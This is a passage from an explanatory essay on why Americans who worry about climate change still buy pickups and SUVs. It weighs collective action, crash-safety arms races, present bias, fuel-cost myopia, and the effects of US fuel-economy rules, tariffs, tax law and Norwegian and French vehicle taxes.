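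None of this undermines the collective action explanation of what people buy, which requires only that buyers bear a small share of the harm themselves and have limited concern for strangers. Buyers' belief that their choice is futile may also be enough to explain what they buy, and Kennedy and Pula's survey suggests that many people doubt ordinary individuals can do much.

### The arms race

A second mechanism is crash safety. In a crash between two vehicles, the heavier one tends to protect its own occupants and endanger those in the lighter one, so each large vehicle on the road gives other people a reason to buy one. A neighbour's carbon dioxide emissions, by contrast, give you no reason to emit more yourself.

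In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, Michelle White (2004) used a national sample of police-reported crashes to estimate how the risk of death depends on the types of vehicle involved. She estimated that for every million light trucks that replaced cars, 34 to 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would die each year. For each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved other people.

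Her data come from vehicles of the 1990s and the turn of the century, and people who choose trucks may also drive differently. In *Pounds That Kill*, Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer (2014) addressed more of these problems with police records from eight states, matched to the weight of each vehicle. They found, across three statistical approaches, that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50%, holding the weight of the victim's own vehicle constant. They put the total cost that drivers impose on others through crashes at $136 billion a year, or 97 cents per gallon of gasoline, and noted that this exceeded the cost of US carbon emissions. However, they used a much lower estimate of the cost of carbon, and at $190 a tonne the emissions would cost more than the crashes.

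A vehicle's shape can add to the danger from its weight. In 2023 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, published a study of 17,897 crashes that each involved one vehicle and one pedestrian. Its researchers used photographs to measure the front ends of nearly 3,000 vehicle models. Pickups, SUVs and vans with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with sloping hoods of 30 inches or less. The researchers allowed for factors such as the speed limit and the pedestrian's age, though crash records can't fully show how fast a driver was going.

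These studies show that big vehicles endanger others, but an arms race also requires people to respond by buying bigger vehicles themselves. Shanjun Li tested this in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice* (2012), using crash data and a model of vehicle demand to simulate what people would have bought if other people's trucks had not given them a safety motive. He attributed about 12% of the new light trucks sold in 2006, and 204 deaths, to the arms race, which suggests that the effect is real but modest. He also estimated that each light truck imposes $2,444 of crash costs on others over its life.

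It may also be weaker now. IIHS researchers reported in 2025 that extra weight protects the occupants of a lighter-than-average vehicle, but that beyond the average it adds little protection while still endangering others. A buyer choosing between a mid-size SUV and a huge pickup would gain little safety from the bigger one. Many buyers probably don't know this, and someone like Michael Powell, the social worker in Maine, will act on how safe they feel. (A worker who uses AI only because colleagues do may be in a similar race.)

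### Why worried truck buyers might vote for rules

If this view is right, worried people should be more willing to support rules that bind everyone than to change their own purchases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can free ride when people vote on a rule, because they are choosing between everyone contributing and no one contributing.

The pickup example shows how large the difference could be. Imagine a rule that replaced each of the roughly 2.1 million pickups built for the US market in a year with a sedan, and suppose that each buyer would lose $1,000 of value. The rule would prevent about $11 billion of climate harm. A completely selfish buyer would still oppose it, since their equal share of that benefit is only about $1.40. But it takes very little concern for others to change the answer. A buyer who counts a stranger's dollar as a millionth of their own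 would value the climate benefit at about $11,000, against $1,000 for their own loss and about $2,100 for the losses of other buyers. The same person would need to count a stranger's dollar at 19 cents before giving up the pickup alone. (Real losses would vary enormously, and forcing sedans on ranchers would be a terrible rule.)

Wanting to end the arms race in vehicle size takes even less concern for others. A limit on weight or hood height could make a selfish driver safer, so some people who don't care about the climate might support one.

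Olson found a similar pattern in American labour unions. Often fewer than 5% of members attended meetings, yet more than 90% voted to make membership compulsory. A 1947 law required a secret ballot before a union could make membership a condition of employment, and unions won all but four of the first 664 votes. The unions chose where to call these votes, presumably in workplaces where they expected to win. Even so, many workers who didn't attend union meetings voted to require themselves to pay for the union.

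In 2026 a climate activist defended a consistent position, close to Sinnott-Armstrong's, in the Washington Examiner article *I'm a climate activist. I also just bought a truck*. The activist thinks that personal responsibility matters, partly because it shapes how people vote, but that climate advocacy has focused too much on what individuals drive and eat. The activist sees systems, institutions and public policy as the main drivers of climate change.

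This view is also convenient. The Sierra Club's *Yes, Actually, Individual Responsibility Is Essential to Solving the Climate Crisis* warns that focusing only on systems can become "cynical self-absolution", and quotes a veteran campaigner who said, "My whole life is a carbon offset." Working 60 hours a week for climate policy, as that campaigner did, may well do more good than choosing a sedan, but merely telling a pollster that you favour stricter rules does very little.

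People can also apply the "too small to matter" argument to regulations. When the EPA repealed its vehicle standards in 2026, it argued that they had no material effect on the harms from climate change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). Yet in 2005 American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, more than most countries' total emissions. A worried buyer who thinks that small contributions never count might accept the EPA's argument and oppose the standards too, but one who thinks only that their own truck is a bad place to start cutting emissions has no reason to accept it.

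Ballot measures can test the prediction, because voters decide whether to accept a cost that everyone else would have to accept too. The test is imperfect because a single vote almost never decides the result, so a voter can support a costly rule at almost no personal risk. But if worried people also reject such rules when the costs are clear, the collective action problem can't be the main reason they buy trucks.

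## The view that distant harms weigh little at the moment of choice

In the collective action account, a buyer weighs the pickup's extra emissions against its advantages and finds that the emissions barely count. Many psychologists doubt that most buyers make this comparison. They think people sincerely worry about the climate, but that a slow harm that falls mostly in the future has little influence on someone in a showroom thinking about legroom and the monthly payment.

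The sociologist Anthony Giddens gave a well-known version of this view. Near the start of the 2009 edition of his book on climate politics, he asked why anyone would "for even a single day longer, continue to drive an SUV", as Elliott notes in *Chancing our arm*, a review of the book. Giddens meant this partly as a metaphor. According to Hot Topic's *Giddens on the politics of climate change*, he added that "we are all SUV drivers", because so few people are prepared for the threats they face. In the second edition of *The Politics of Climate Change*, Giddens (2011) dropped the SUV from the opening question and asked why most people act as though they can ignore such a large threat.

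Giddens calls his answer Giddens's paradox. People can't see or feel the dangers of global warming in daily life, so many will do nothing concrete about them. But if they wait until the dangers are obvious, it will be too late, because most of the greenhouse gases will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Giddens sees people's tendency to discount the future as part of the same problem, and compares it to teenagers smoking because they can hardly imagine being 40.

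The view that distant harms weigh little at the moment of choice is a loose explanation as it stands. Giddens expects to hear excuses such as "I'm not going to change unless others do" and the claim that one individual makes no difference. Both describe a collective action problem, and even a person who thought about the climate constantly could offer either. The best way to separate the effect of distance from free riding is to look at future risks where the person who acts would get the whole benefit. If people neglect those too, free riding can't explain that neglect.

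### What makes people worry enough to act

Much of the psychological research comes from Elke Weber of Princeton University. One of her themes is that people respond differently to risks they have lived through and risks they have only read about. In laboratory studies, people draw repeatedly from decks of cards that differ in the size and likelihood of wins and losses, and they give the most weight to recent draws. A rare loss usually hasn't turned up lately, so they pay it too little attention, and when it does turn up they overreact. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, suggests that public concern about the climate behaves in a similar way, too low on average and too volatile after an unusually hot or cold season, although she describes the evidence for this as anecdotal. (Voters may make a related mistake if they reward disaster relief more than preparation.)

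Experience doesn't always produce concern, however. People in parts of Alaska and Florida who saw physical signs of climate change became more worried and more willing to act, but some people who had been through floods did not, perhaps because they didn't connect the floods with climate change. Beliefs also affect what people remember. Weber asked farmers in Illinois to recall the temperature and rainfall of seven earlier growing seasons. Only those who believed that the local climate was changing remembered a trend, but their memories were about as inaccurate as those of farmers who believed it was stable.

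People also seem to dread climate change much less than the hurricanes it makes worse. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Weber (2020) describes a study by one of her doctoral students, who asked people to rate climate change alongside many other hazards. Climate change scored far below average on dread, while extreme weather events and natural disasters scored high.

A second theme is the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people who start worrying about one thing worry less about another. In one experiment, researchers asked Argentine farmers to rate their worry about politics, the weather, input costs and crop prices, then gave them a forecast of a bad growing season. The farmers' worry about the weather rose, but their worry about politics fell, although the political situation in the scenario had not changed.

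The pandemic was a much larger test of the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, and the idea did not do well. For *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and also found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen. Attention seems to run short, rather than worry. This helps the psychologists' case about cars, because someone can worry about the climate all year and still not think about it when they buy a truck.

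Weber's third theme, the "single action bias", comes from her work with the same kind of farmers in east central Illinois. To protect themselves, some of those who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, for instance by irrigating. Others changed how they sold their crops, for instance by locking in a price on the futures market, or lobbied for government measures such as changes to ethanol taxes. Hardly any did more than one of these, though a combination might have been wiser. Weber compares worry to a flag that goes up when people sense danger and comes down as soon as they have done something, whether or not it was the most effective action.

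In later research, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to have signed up for crop insurance. A more ordinary explanation is that storage already gives farmers some protection against a bad year, so insurance may be worth less to them. These were also comparisons between farmers who had made their own choices, not experiments. Some drivers may install solar panels and then feel entitled to a large SUV, but we can't estimate how many from the Illinois study.

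### Planning to buy the efficient car next year

Economists have a more precise account of why people put off sensible things. Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, beyond steady discounting of the future. The usual formula, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s, is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what a person gains or loses now, u₁ is what they gain or lose in a year, and so on. The factor δ reduces the weight of each further year by the same proportion. It is not the δ in the interest-rate formula, which was a risk of extinction. The factor β reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now. If β is 1, the person discounts steadily and sticks to their plans. If it is below 1, they may change a plan simply because the time to act on it has arrived.

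Suppose an efficient car costs $1,500 more than the alternative and saves $200 a year in fuel for 12 years. With δ at 0.97, the savings are worth about $1,980 at the time of purchase, before β is applied. For someone planning to buy next year, the extra cost and the savings both lie in the future, so β reduces them equally. The savings still exceed the cost, and the buyer sincerely plans to get the efficient car. A year later, the $1,500 is due immediately and β reduces only the savings. With β at 0.7, they are worth about $1,390, which is less than the extra cost, so the buyer decides against the efficient car.

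A pollster who asked the buyer in this example in the first year would have recorded an honest intention, even though the buyer's later choice at the dealership contradicted it. So hypothetical bias in the survey is only one possible reason why people tell AP-NORC that they are likely to make their next car electric and then don't.

The example depends on the buyer paying cash, but most Americans who get a new vehicle borrow or lease. If a lender spreads the extra $1,500 over five years at 7% interest, the buyer pays about $356 a year, all of it after the day of purchase. With the same β and δ, those payments count as about $1,140 on that day, less than the $1,390 of fuel savings, so the same present-biased buyer would choose the efficient car. Much of the comfort of a large SUV also comes later, over the years of driving it. Present bias in the strict sense therefore explains less about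 vehicle choice than it first appears to, unless buyers focus on the monthly payment and forget the cost of fuel.

How much people discount the future also depends on how they think about the choice. When asked whether to delay a purchase or a reward, people tend to first list reasons for having it now, and those reasons make it harder to think of reasons to wait. People discounted the future far less when Weber and her colleagues prompted them to begin with the reasons for waiting. The name of a cost can have a similar effect. In another of these studies, 65% of Republicans were willing to pay a fee for carbon emissions on purchases such as airline tickets when the researchers called it an offset, but only 27% when they called it a tax.

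Retirement saving gives better evidence than car choice that people fail to carry out their own plans, because the saver gets the whole benefit. In *Defined Contribution Pensions* (2002), Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Andrew Metrick compared employees' survey answers at a large US company with their later behaviour in its retirement plan. Of every 100 employees, 68 said they were saving too little, and 24 planned to raise their contributions within two months. Only three did so within four months. At a company that held seminars on saving, every attendee who had not yet joined the retirement plan said they would. Six months later 14% of them had, compared with 7% of employees who had not attended.

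These employees gained nothing by free riding, and the step they put off was mostly paperwork. A saver can postpone the decision indefinitely, but someone whose car has died has to replace it this month. Postponement can't explain why that person chooses the SUV over the sedan, although it may explain why they haven't looked into electric cars or put a charger in the garage.

Research on intentions in general is more encouraging. Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb conclude in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016) that people carry out their intentions about half the time. They had earlier pooled 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions, and found that behaviour also changed, by roughly half as much in standardised units. Intentions clearly matter, but a person who worries about the climate may never have formed an intention about what to drive.

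### Do buyers neglect their own fuel bills?

The most direct test for vehicles is whether buyers consider their own future fuel costs. A buyer who fully counts these costs would pay up to $1 more for a car to avoid $1 of future fuel costs, after ordinary discounting. A cash buyer with a β of 0.7 would pay at most 70 cents. Three well-known studies give quite different answers.

In *Are Consumers Myopic?* (2013), Meghan Busse, Christopher Knittel and Florian Zettelmeyer studied how the prices of new and used cars responded to changes in gasoline prices. If buyers care about fuel costs, a rise in gasoline prices should make inefficient cars cheaper relative to efficient ones, and the size of the change shows how heavily buyers discount future fuel costs. The researchers inferred discount rates similar to the interest rates on car loans, and concluded that there was little evidence of short-sightedness.

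In *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox* (2014), Hunt Allcott and Nathan Wozny also used changes in gasoline prices, but looked at how they affected the prices of used vehicles. They estimated that buyers would pay 76 cents to avoid $1 of future fuel costs, discounted at 6% a year.

Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2019), in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, found much greater neglect of fuel costs. They studied car prices after Hyundai and Kia had to correct overstated fuel-economy ratings for about 1.6 million vehicles. The carmakers immediately changed the figures on websites and dealers' lots. The cars themselves had not changed, so any fall in price should reflect how buyers valued the difference in fuel economy. Prices of the affected models fell by 1.2%, or just under $300, according to NBER's *Car Buyers Seem to Undervalue Fuel Economy*. That was far less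 than the extra fuel would cost. At a 4% discount rate, buyers acted as if $1 of fuel costs were worth only 16 to 39 cents.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of discount rate. For a buyer who borrows at 12%, saving $100 a year on fuel for 12 years is worth $619 today. A researcher who used 6% would value the same savings at $838 and conclude that the buyer counted only 74 cents of each dollar, which is close to what Allcott and Wozny found. So buyers in the first two studies may have behaved in much the same way. The Hyundai and Kia result is harder to explain this way, since even the 39-cent figure would require a discount rate of about 25% over 12 years.

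Buyers who expect a jump in gasoline prices to be temporary should pay only a little more for an efficient car. A researcher who assumes that the high price will last would mistake this for neglect of future fuel costs. In the Hyundai and Kia case, some buyers may have distrusted the original ratings or read reviews that reported worse mileage, so they would have learned less from the correction. When demand falls, dealers and carmakers can also sell fewer cars instead of cutting prices, so researchers have to make assumptions about demand to work out what buyers would have paid.

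But the biggest difference is probably in what people notice. Drivers see the price of gasoline on roadside signs every day, and a sharp rise leads the news. The ratings correction also got national coverage, but for most models it changed the figure by only a mile or two per gallon, which is easy to overlook. Buyers probably respond fairly well to large, obvious differences in running costs and poorly to small ones. Telling them more may not help. Allcott and Knittel later ran experiments that gave car shoppers information about fuel costs, including at dealerships, and could not detect any effect on the fuel economy of the cars they bought.

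For the average pickup and sedan, the three answers imply very different buyers. At 12,000 miles a year and $3 a gallon, the pickup's extra fuel over 15 years is worth about $6,200 today at a 6% discount rate and $7,100 at 4%. A buyer who behaves as Allcott and Wozny estimate would overlook about $1,500 of it. If the estimates from Gillingham and colleagues applied, the buyer would overlook between $4,300 and $6,000 of their own money, about as much as the entire $5,400 of climate harm that falls on other people. (They probably don't apply in full, because anyone can tell that a pickup uses more fuel than a sedan.)

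If buyers overlook thousands of dollars of their own costs, their choices don't show that they are indifferent to strangers. But if Busse and her colleagues are right, buyers do look years ahead when the money is theirs. They would then be leaving out the climate because the harm falls on other people, as the collective action account predicts. On the whole, the evidence from gasoline prices favours that account for the choice between a truck and a sedan, while inattention is more plausible for the choice between two similar SUVs.

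### Most people already think climate change is near

Giddens's paradox also makes a claim about belief, that people see the danger as remote. Psychologists call this "psychological distance", meaning how far away something seems in time and place, how uncertain it seems, and how different the people it affects seem from oneself. A great deal of advice on communicating about the climate assumes that this distance is what stops people from acting, and that the remedy is to talk about local floods and heatwaves instead of polar bears. (Arguments over whether to present AI risks as near or far often make the same assumption.)

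van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for this. They began with 27 opinion polls from around the world, in which most people thought that climate change was already happening and was happening near them. This isn't new. In a 1997 Gallup poll 48% of Americans thought it had already begun, according to Grist, which also interviewed van Valkengoed. She blamed some of the confusion on misreadings of a much-cited 2011 study, in which more than half of the Britons surveyed expected to see effects where they lived. Other researchers often cite it as if it had found the opposite.

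The review also found no dependable link between distance and inaction. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) reports that in some of the studies, people who thought of climate change as affecting faraway places were more willing to support action. This may be partly because they were concerned for people poorer or more exposed than themselves. Van Valkengoed and her colleagues also examined 30 studies that tried to make climate change feel closer. More than 80% of these did not show that doing so led people to do more.

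Two large experiments since then have given mixed results. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also offered participants a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for certain combinations, and paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed. No intervention increased the number of trees, and making climate change feel closer seemed to reduce it. Longer interventions may have used up people's patience. When the researchers adjusted for the time the interventions took, five increased tree planting, but making climate change feel closer still did not.

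Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result from the same set of interventions in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification*. In their task, 3,055 people in six countries chose between resting and clicking rapidly on boxes to earn money for charity. Half of the choices benefited a climate charity and half a food charity, and every choice took the same amount of time. Without any intervention, people worked slightly harder for food. Reducing psychological distance raised the share of choices to work for the climate by about 3.5 percentage points relative to food, which removed the difference. This is a better-designed test of effort than the tree task, but the effect is small, and clicking for ten seconds is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a preferred car.

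So the simple version of Giddens's paradox, in which people do nothing because they think the danger is far off, looks wrong for most of the public. A narrower version, in which distant harms weigh little at the moment of choice, is still plausible. People have to think about climate change when a poll asks whether it is happening, but they may not think about it when buying a car. They may also believe that climate change is already happening but expect the worst of it to fall on others, as the Yale and George Mason survey suggests.

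People who believe strongly in climate change may still make little effort to address it, even while they are being reminded of it. In the clicking experiment, Cutler and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 across the whole sample between belief in climate change and willingness to work for the climate charity. Belief therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in how hard people were prepared to work, although every relevant screen mentioned the climate and the task required very little of them.

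## The view that prices, rules and carmakers shape what people drive

The first three explanations start with a buyer choosing among the vehicles on a dealer's lot. The fourth starts with why those vehicles are there and why they cost what they do. On this view, most people choose from what is affordable and easy to get, so changes in taxes, regulations or carmakers' plans would change what people drive even if their opinions about the climate stayed the same.

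"Feebates" charge buyers of inefficient vehicles a fee and give buyers of efficient ones a rebate. In older work cited by the energy research group RMI (2017), David Greene and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the effect would come from carmakers improving what they sell, and only 10% from buyers choosing differently. Carmakers would still be responding to what they expect people to buy, but most of the fuel savings would come without buyers switching to a different kind of vehicle.

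### How US rules favour large vehicles

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. They apply to fleet averages, so a carmaker can sell a model that uses a lot of fuel if it sells enough efficient ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets one fuel economy target for a company's cars and a lower one for its light trucks.

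The lower target gave carmakers a reason to build family vehicles that count as trucks. Even the Trump administration, which wants much weaker standards, accepts this. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to rewrite the system, says the separate standards nearly eliminated the station wagon in favour of minivans and crossovers (SUVs built like cars). It adds that most vehicles in the truck class can't realistically go off road and are little use for cargo, and that many have features only to meet the legal definition. One way to qualify has been to fit a third row of seats that folds flat, according to S&P Global.

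Since model year 2011 the targets have also depended on a vehicle's footprint, the area of the rectangle between its four tires. Regulators had a good reason for this. The earlier targets took no account of size, which encouraged carmakers to sell smaller, lighter cars that protected their occupants less well in a crash. But under the new system, a bigger vehicle gets an easier target. In 2012 the smallest cars had to average about 36 miles per gallon (mpg) and the largest only 28, according to EPIC's *Four proposals to improve the design of fuel economy standards*. Between those limits, the formula for cars was

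1 / target = 0.0005308 × footprint + 0.006057

with the footprint in square feet. Light trucks had a similar formula with different constants. The two formulas give these targets for a small crossover:

| Class in 2012 | 45 square feet | 48 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 33.4 mpg | 31.7 mpg |
| Light truck | 28.3 mpg | 27.2 mpg |

These are laboratory figures, which are higher than real-world mileage. Suppose a carmaker stretched the smaller car by three square feet and added four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance for it to count as a truck. The car's target would fall by about 6 mpg. Its fuel economy would also fall, but probably by less, so the company could comply more easily.

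Import tariffs favour trucks less directly. Since 1964 the United States has charged a 25% tariff on imported light trucks, imposed in a dispute over European tariffs on American chicken. The standard tariff on cars is 2.5%. The truck tariff makes pickups more expensive for buyers, but it also keeps out foreign competition, especially from small, cheap pickups, which makes large ones very profitable for American companies to build and advertise. It explains little of the shift to SUVs, because customs officials treat most SUVs as cars. The gap between the two tariffs narrowed in 2025, when the Trump administration added new tariffs on imported cars. Under that year's trade deals, cars from Japan and the European Union face a 15% tariff.

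Tax law helps some business owners buy heavy vehicles. The annual limits on deducting the cost of a business car don't apply in the same way to vehicles rated above 6,000 pounds fully loaded. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored full first-year write-offs, so a business can deduct the whole cost of an $80,000 heavy SUV at once. For an $80,000 sedan bought in 2025, the first-year limit was $20,200, and deducting the rest would take another seven years. At a 24% tax rate and a 6% discount rate, deducting everything immediately instead is worth about $2,100. A contractor or an estate agent may benefit from this, but most households can't claim it. A separate federal tax of $1,000 to $7,700 on gas-guzzling cars exempts SUVs and pickups.

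### What is left of the standards

Congress and the Trump administration have greatly weakened the fuel-economy and emissions rules since 2025. In July 2025, Congress cut the penalty for missing a fuel-economy target to zero, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). General Motors had paid $128.2 million in penalties for 2016 and 2017, according to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025).

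The EPA had a parallel set of greenhouse gas standards, also based on footprint and looser for trucks. On 12 February 2026 it repealed them, along with their legal basis, its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. According to Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the repeal covers model years from 2012 onwards. J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026) states that the repeal took effect on 20 April and that federal rules no longer require carmakers to measure or report these emissions.

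NHTSA then finished rewriting the fuel-economy standards in September 2026. The average that carmakers must reach by 2031 fell from 50.4 mpg to 34.9, and officials will change how vehicles are classified as cars or trucks from 2030, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026). The Department of Transportation expects the change to cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300. But the Environmental Defense Fund pointed out that NHTSA, in its own analysis, projected that Americans would spend an average of $1,600 more on gasoline, Roll Call reported.

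The footprint targets still exist, but a carmaker that misses them pays nothing. Carmakers therefore have much less incentive than before to enlarge vehicles or to make them efficient. They redesign a model about every five years, so most vehicles now on sale still reflect the old rules.

### Do size-based rules make vehicles bigger?

Carmakers may not have acted on the incentive to build bigger vehicles. In *Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (2012), Kate Whitefoot and Steven Skerlos estimated how they might respond to the footprint targets. In their model, competing carmakers could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology or give up some acceleration for better mileage. Each company chose whatever earned it the most, given what its rivals did.

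In a University of Michigan study of US fuel economy (CAFE) standards, vehicles got bigger in 20 of 21 scenarios with different assumptions, according to Science & Enterprise. The average vehicle in 2014 was projected to grow by 1 to 16 square feet, lowering fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. In the university's release, *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), Skerlos compared the extra emissions to those of three to ten coal-fired power plants.

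The range of 1 to 16 square feet is so wide that the model is mainly useful for showing the direction of the effect. The actual increase has been near the bottom of that range. According to the EPA, the average footprint was 51.5 square feet in 2024, only about 5% more than in 2008. Some of that growth comes from people moving from sedans to SUVs, possibly for other reasons.

The evidence from Japan is better, because it comes from cars that companies actually built. Japan's fuel-economy targets fell in steps as a car's weight increased. Under the 2010 standards, a car weighing 1,265 kilograms had to achieve 16 kilometres per litre (about 38 mpg), but a car one kilogram heavier needed only 13 (about 31 mpg). If carmakers ignored the rules when choosing a car's weight, we would not expect models to cluster just above these thresholds.

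In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that the weights of cars in Japan clustered at the thresholds in the rules. They compared the actual distribution of weights with a smooth one to estimate how many cars the companies had made heavier in response to the rules. In an early draft, they estimated that 10% of vehicles were bunched at the thresholds. They put the harm from the extra weight, such as more dangerous crashes, at about $1,500 per affected car, or $700 million a year across the Japanese market.

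Buyers' preferences don't easily explain this clustering, since buyers have little reason to want a car that weighs exactly 1,266 kilograms. The Japanese result shows that carmakers will alter a vehicle to get an easier target, but not how much of the American shift to SUVs they caused that way. Adding a few kilograms is much easier than moving the wheels apart, and the American targets change smoothly, so there is no threshold to aim for.

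### Norway

Norway is the best-known case of prices changing what people drive. Its governments had long taxed new cars heavily, partly by weight, so they could make electric cars cheap by not taxing them. They first waived the purchase tax in 1990. Over the next 15 years they also let electric cars skip road tolls, park free in public spaces and use bus lanes, and in 2001 exempted them from the 25% value-added tax (VAT).

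The Norwegian EV Association illustrated the effect of tax with two versions of the Volkswagen Golf. The electric one cost about €11,000 more than the petrol one before tax, but about €800 less after tax.

These incentives achieved very little in their first 20 years. Electric cars were still under 1% of new cars in 2010, because the few on sale were mostly small, slow and short-ranged. Then carmakers brought out better ones, such as the Nissan Leaf and the Tesla Model S. The electric share rose to 17% in 2015, 54% in 2020 and 96% in 2025, according to the Norwegian Road Federation. This growth required both low taxes and good cars, which ordinary buyers could not provide themselves.

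Norwegians don't seem to have been unusually worried about the climate when they began switching to electric cars. In *Scepticism in a changing climate* (2015), Bruce Tranter and Kate Booth compared 14 countries using surveys from around 2010. They classed 15% of Norwegians as climate sceptics, the second-highest share after Australia and slightly more than the 12% in the United States. Scepticism isn't a direct measure of worry, but the result makes it hard to argue that Norwegians switched because they cared far more about the climate than Americans did.

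In a 2016 study by Kristin Bjerkan and colleagues, more than 80% of about 3,400 Norwegian electric car owners surveyed called the exemptions from purchase tax and VAT critical to their decision to buy one. Owners may not know exactly what persuaded them, but few would have a reason to exaggerate how much they cared about tax.

Norway is also a rich country with cheap hydroelectric power and no large carmaker to lobby against the policy, and the tax break was enormous, so a small incentive elsewhere might do much less. Nor did Norwegians lose their taste for big vehicles. Their best-selling car in recent years has been the Tesla Model Y, an SUV that weighs around two tonnes. The taxes changed what powers the family SUV, but people kept buying family SUVs. (The government has since begun to tax electric cars by weight, and in 2026 it lowered the price above which buyers pay VAT to 300,000 kroner,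 or roughly $30,000.)

### France's tax on weight

France has tried to discourage heavy vehicles by taxing their weight. From January 2022, buyers paid €10 for every kilogram above 1,800, with an exemption for electric cars. The government lowered the threshold to 1,600 kilograms in 2024 and to 1,500 in 2026, and raised the rates for the heaviest vehicles. The tax on a two-tonne petrol SUV rose from €2,000 in 2022 to about €5,500 in 2024. Its effect is difficult to isolate because France was also raising a separate tax on cars with high carbon dioxide emissions.

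That tax began in 2008 as a feebate, with rebates of up to €1,000 for most clean cars and fees of up to €2,600 for the dirtiest. *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* (2014), by Xavier D'Haultfœuille, Pauline Givord and Xavier Boutin, describes buyers' rapid shift towards the subsidised cars as "spectacular". But the rebates were generous enough to increase total car sales, and the paper estimates that overall emissions rose. The French evidence supports the view that prices change what people buy, but it also suggests that these changes don't always help the climate.

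### The case that carmakers follow demand

Carmakers disagree with this view. They say they build large vehicles because people want them, and that it is regulators who have ignored buyers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, noted in its *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026) that the previous standards assumed plug-in vehicles would reach almost 34% of sales by 2031. In model year 2024 their share was about 6%, excluding companies such as Tesla that sell only plug-ins. Of the 18 carmakers that sold conventional vehicles that year, 14 fell short of their required combined fuel economy.

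These figures suggest that, at the prices on offer, buyers wanted far fewer plug-in vehicles than regulators had hoped. They are little evidence of whether people would choose a truck over a wagon if the rules treated both alike.

The carmakers have a better argument from history. According to the EPA, the average weight and horsepower of new vehicles rose steadily for about 20 years from the early 1980s, long before the footprint targets were introduced. Those targets therefore can't have started the trend, but the looser targets for trucks were already in place and may have contributed.

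The most persuasive evidence that demand drives SUV sales comes from abroad. SUVs made up 48% of car sales worldwide in 2023, according to the International Energy Agency, and most of those buyers live in countries without America's truck class or its chicken tariff. Many people evidently like sitting high up in a roomy vehicle. US rules probably made the American shift to SUVs larger and the vehicles heavier, but a similar shift would have happened without them.

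Carmakers' defenders can also point out that voters have some control over the rules. Donald Trump campaigned in 2024 against what he called an electric vehicle mandate, won, and got rid of it. If people can remove rules they dislike, then the rules that last must partly reflect what people want. This is true up to a point, although hardly anyone votes on the definition of a light truck. It may also help to explain why Norway's policy survived governments of both left and right, since what most buyers noticed was a cheaper car. (Ballots on carbon taxes, where voters can see the cost, are a harder test.)

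### Telling this view apart from the first

If car purchases change sharply after a change in prices or rules, while worry about the climate stays about the same, then purchases are a poor measure of that worry. In that case, buying a truck doesn't show that someone's worry is weak. A response to prices alone doesn't refute the broader view that purchases show what people really want, because Samuelson's theory also predicts that people will buy less of something when its price goes up.

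In January 2007 the Norwegian government began to base part of its car purchase tax on carbon dioxide emissions. Alice Ciccone estimated in a 2018 study that the reform cut the average new car's emissions by about 7.5 grams per kilometre within the year, partly because many buyers switched to diesel. Growing concern about the climate at the time is unlikely to explain the sudden switch to diesel.

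In Denmark, sales of electric cars fell from more than 4,000 in 2015 to about 700 in 2017 after the government began to phase in a tax on them. When Americans lost a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 at the end of September 2025, the electric share of new vehicle sales fell from about 10.5% in the third quarter to 5.8% in the fourth, according to Cox Automotive. Many buyers in both countries had rushed to beat the deadlines, so the lasting effects were smaller than these figures suggest. Americans' worry about the climate did not fall as sharply, and in March 2026 Gallup found it close to its record high.

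Gasoline prices may have had a similar effect. Gasoline averaged about $3.60 a gallon in 2012, when the truck share was at its recent low. The share grew quickly after the price fell sharply in late 2014, even as worry about the climate rose.

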